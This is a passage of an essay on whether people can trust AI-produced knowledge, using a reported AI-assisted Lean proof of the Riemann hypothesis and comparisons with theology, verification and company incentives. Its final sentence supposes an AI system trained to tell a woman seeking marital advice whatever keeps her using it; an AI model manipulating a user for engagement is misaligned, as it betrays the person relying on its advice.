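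That advice goes too far for mathematics, where a reader can check a proof no matter what produced it. It makes more sense for a medical recommendation, where a plausible explanation may persuade a patient who cannot check it. Aquinas thought that a student who hears only authorities gains no understanding. A student who accepts a false explanation may be worse off, because he will stop looking for the true one.

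### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it had become the most famous open problem in mathematics.

It concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the sum

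1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that at every other zero, the real part of *s* is ½.

These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards the estimate is wrong by less than

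√*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π.

For *x* = 1,000,000 this limit is about 550. The formula gives about 78,628 primes and the actual number is 78,498, so the error is about 130. Nobody can count the primes up to 10⁴⁰, but mathematicians now know that the formula gets about the first seventeen digits of the total right.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

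1. The statement of the hypothesis is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts have vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Formal arguments that take set theory for granted show that two of these checkers would never let a false proof through. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that all 175,187 modules had passed Lean's own checker. A separate checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the same company as the proof. This would be a concern if nobody else had run checks, but others have.

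The checkers examined an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. Mathematicians therefore don't need to know whether Claude or Anthropic is honest. Croesus, by contrast, had to rely on the honesty of the priests at Delphi for everything he could not test.

People still have to trust that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that no checker can establish this. In one project Collas cites, the checker Lean had accepted a statement that was not the intended theorem, because Lean assigns arbitrary values to functions where they are undefined, such as 0 for 1 ÷ 0. The risk of a mismatch is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and specialists have studied it closely.

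### Knowing that, without knowing why

The three gaps that separate people from a mystery look very different for the Riemann hypothesis. Most people could never derive it, but a derivation exists, and computers have checked it. Mathematicians also know what the hypothesis says and can draw consequences from it, as Schoenfeld did, while Sperber's pupil Bob can do very little of this with the Trinity. But mathematicians don't understand why the hypothesis is true. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that no one has read the code through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

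Buzzard describes the condition of Aquinas's empty student, who is certain that a thing is so but can't see why. Alpöge did not publish an explanation in ordinary mathematical prose. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said such a paper would be over 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking and said the true figure was about 60,000. He also guessed that most of the proof would prove unnecessary. Even if someone cut it to a readable length, a specialist might follow every line and still not see why the whole argument works.

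De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because they give people reasons for belief that do not depend on anyone's word. In principle, a reader can work through a proof alone. To serve this purpose, they say, proofs have needed to be intelligible and shareable.

Someone who runs a checker doesn't take Alpöge's word for the theorem, but she doesn't see for herself that it is true either. She depends on software as a shopkeeper depends on a calculator. "Empty" also seems too strong. Many published theorems, like Schoenfeld's, assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without knowing why the hypothesis holds.

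There may also be less to understand than people expected. Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new type of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any human could. Some truths may have no explanation beyond the steps that prove them. For instance, anyone can check the fifth powers that refuted Euler's conjecture, but there may be no further reason why they add up. It is too early to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is like this, particularly if Alpöge is right that most of the proof is unnecessary.

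Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's famous move. Mathematicians evidently want to understand it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. In the summer, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on what he calls digestion, which includes explaining the result, refereeing it, and eventually giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted by McBurnett).

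Like Anselm, mathematicians have accepted a truth and are now looking for the reasons behind it. But they accepted it because it had been checked, not on faith. The First Vatican Council also taught that nobody can fully understand a mystery in this life, whereas no known obstacle would stop mathematicians from fully understanding this truth.

### Is understanding the real product?

Collas, writing three months before the Riemann proof, argued that theorems and proofs had always been only the "residue" of mathematics. Its product is human understanding, which each person has to rebuild in their own mind. Machines can now produce the residue easily, but correct proofs that nobody has absorbed add nothing to what mathematicians understand. Collas warns against trading science for an oracle, which gives answers without explaining them.

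Collas considers a worry expressed by younger mathematicians that machines may leave nothing to discover. The worry resembles Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that contains every possible book, and so every theorem and proof. Collas replies that mathematicians have always known that somebody else could find any result they found. Machines may make it rarer for a person to be first, but they cannot take away the experience of going from confusion to understanding, which each person does alone.

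The Vilna Gaon would have agreed, since he preferred what he had worked out himself to anything an angel could tell him. He could turn the angels away without affecting other scholars, but even if a young mathematician refuses to use AI, somebody else can still ask it about her problem. Collas describes how the mathematician William Thurston proved so much about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field within a couple of years, though Thurston insisted that plenty remained to be understood. AI could lead people to leave many fields at once.

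Collas seems to go too far in saying that a machine's proof adds nothing to understanding. Lessing's arithmetic pupils can use the total their master gives them to see when their working is wrong. A mathematician who knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true can likewise stop looking for a counterexample and reject any argument that implies there is one. Collas also accepts that AI can help people understand, for instance by letting a student spend an afternoon testing an idea that used to take months to test.

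Collas suggests four questions to put to any AI company that announces a mathematical result:

- Is the complete argument public, including the understanding behind it?
- Who chose the problem and its wording, and when?
- Who has checked the result independently?
- Is there a named person whom others can question, so that they can build on it?

The Riemann proof does well on the second and third questions. On the first, the code is public but an explanation is not. On the fourth, mathematicians can write to Alpöge, but Landymore reports him saying that he cannot produce anything readable. A theologian does worst on the third question, because no one can check a mystery independently.

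### What carries over

Aquinas thought faith was more certain than science because it rests on God, who cannot lie or make mistakes. No AI system has that standing. In First Proof, a test that Collas describes, expert referees found that AI had solved seven of ten research problems well enough for publication. The track-record calculation that gave 0.98 for a source with 50 right answers out of 50 puts the chance of success on the next such problem at (7 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 67%. People can learn less from companies' announcements. In August 2026 OpenAI reported solving ten long-open problems for about $2,000 each, but Collas notes that it did not say how many it had attempted. Cicero tells a similar story about Diagoras, a Greek atheist. When a friend showed him pictures of people who had prayed and survived storms at sea, Diagoras asked where the pictures of those who had drowned were.

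Aquinas's case for completely firm assent therefore does not apply to a claim that rests only on an AI's word. Locke's rule that people should believe no more firmly than their evidence allows still applies, and so does Calvin's attack on people who are content to know nothing. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link to check it against its source. By contrast, Aquinas's ploughman was supposed to know a list of articles of faith for himself.

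People can test many of AI's answers, some better than others. Collas contrasts mathematics, where anyone can check a proof, with experimental science, where checking takes equipment and money. Claims about an AI system's performance are even harder to check, because the company that develops the system controls access to it. Where people can test the answers, two of Aquinas's reasons for revealing truths that reason could prove easily apply to AI too. An AI can give people a truth much sooner than they would have found it, and can give it to people who lack the time or talent to find it. Where nobody can test the answer, a good record on other questions supports only limited confidence, as it did with the oracle at Delphi. But people can set hidden tests for an AI, which they cannot do for mysteries.

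Believers also accept mysteries because they think their salvation depends on them. Pascal's wager needs an infinite reward, and Aquinas's argument that God had to reveal the Trinity depends on human life having a purpose beyond reason. Neither argument gives anyone a reason to believe an AI. The stakes of an AI's answer can still be high, as when a patient must decide quickly about an operation, but they are finite, and she can weigh them as she would in any other decision. When nothing urgent depends on the answer, people can follow Calvin's advice about obscure matters and suspend judgement.

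Arguments from loyalty apply poorly to AI for a similar reason. Aquinas praised the believer who was willing to believe before he had reasons, and John Paul II valued belief because it joins one person to another. A wife may reasonably feel hurt if her husband checks everything she tells him. But nobody wrongs a program by checking its answers, so loyalty gives a user no reason not to check.

The companies that train AI systems also have interests of their own. Lange suggests that AI may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because it works without social or economic pressure, but the companies are under such pressure even if the program is not. Collas observes that the companies producing impressive test results also benefit from them. OpenAI has offered free access to a hundred thousand scientists, and Collas warns that they could come to depend on something the company can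 withdraw.

A believer can say that God gains nothing by deceiving anyone, but priests can gain from deception, and so can AI companies. Kant's complaint about guardians who profit from other people's immaturity therefore applies to AI with little change, and so does his remedy of public criticism. Critics could examine the Riemann proof without Anthropic's permission. A woman who asks an AI system whether to leave her husband has much less protection. She can ask for its reasons, compare its advice with a friend's and remember how its earlier advice turned out, but she cannot tell whether its makers trained it to say whatever would keep her using it.
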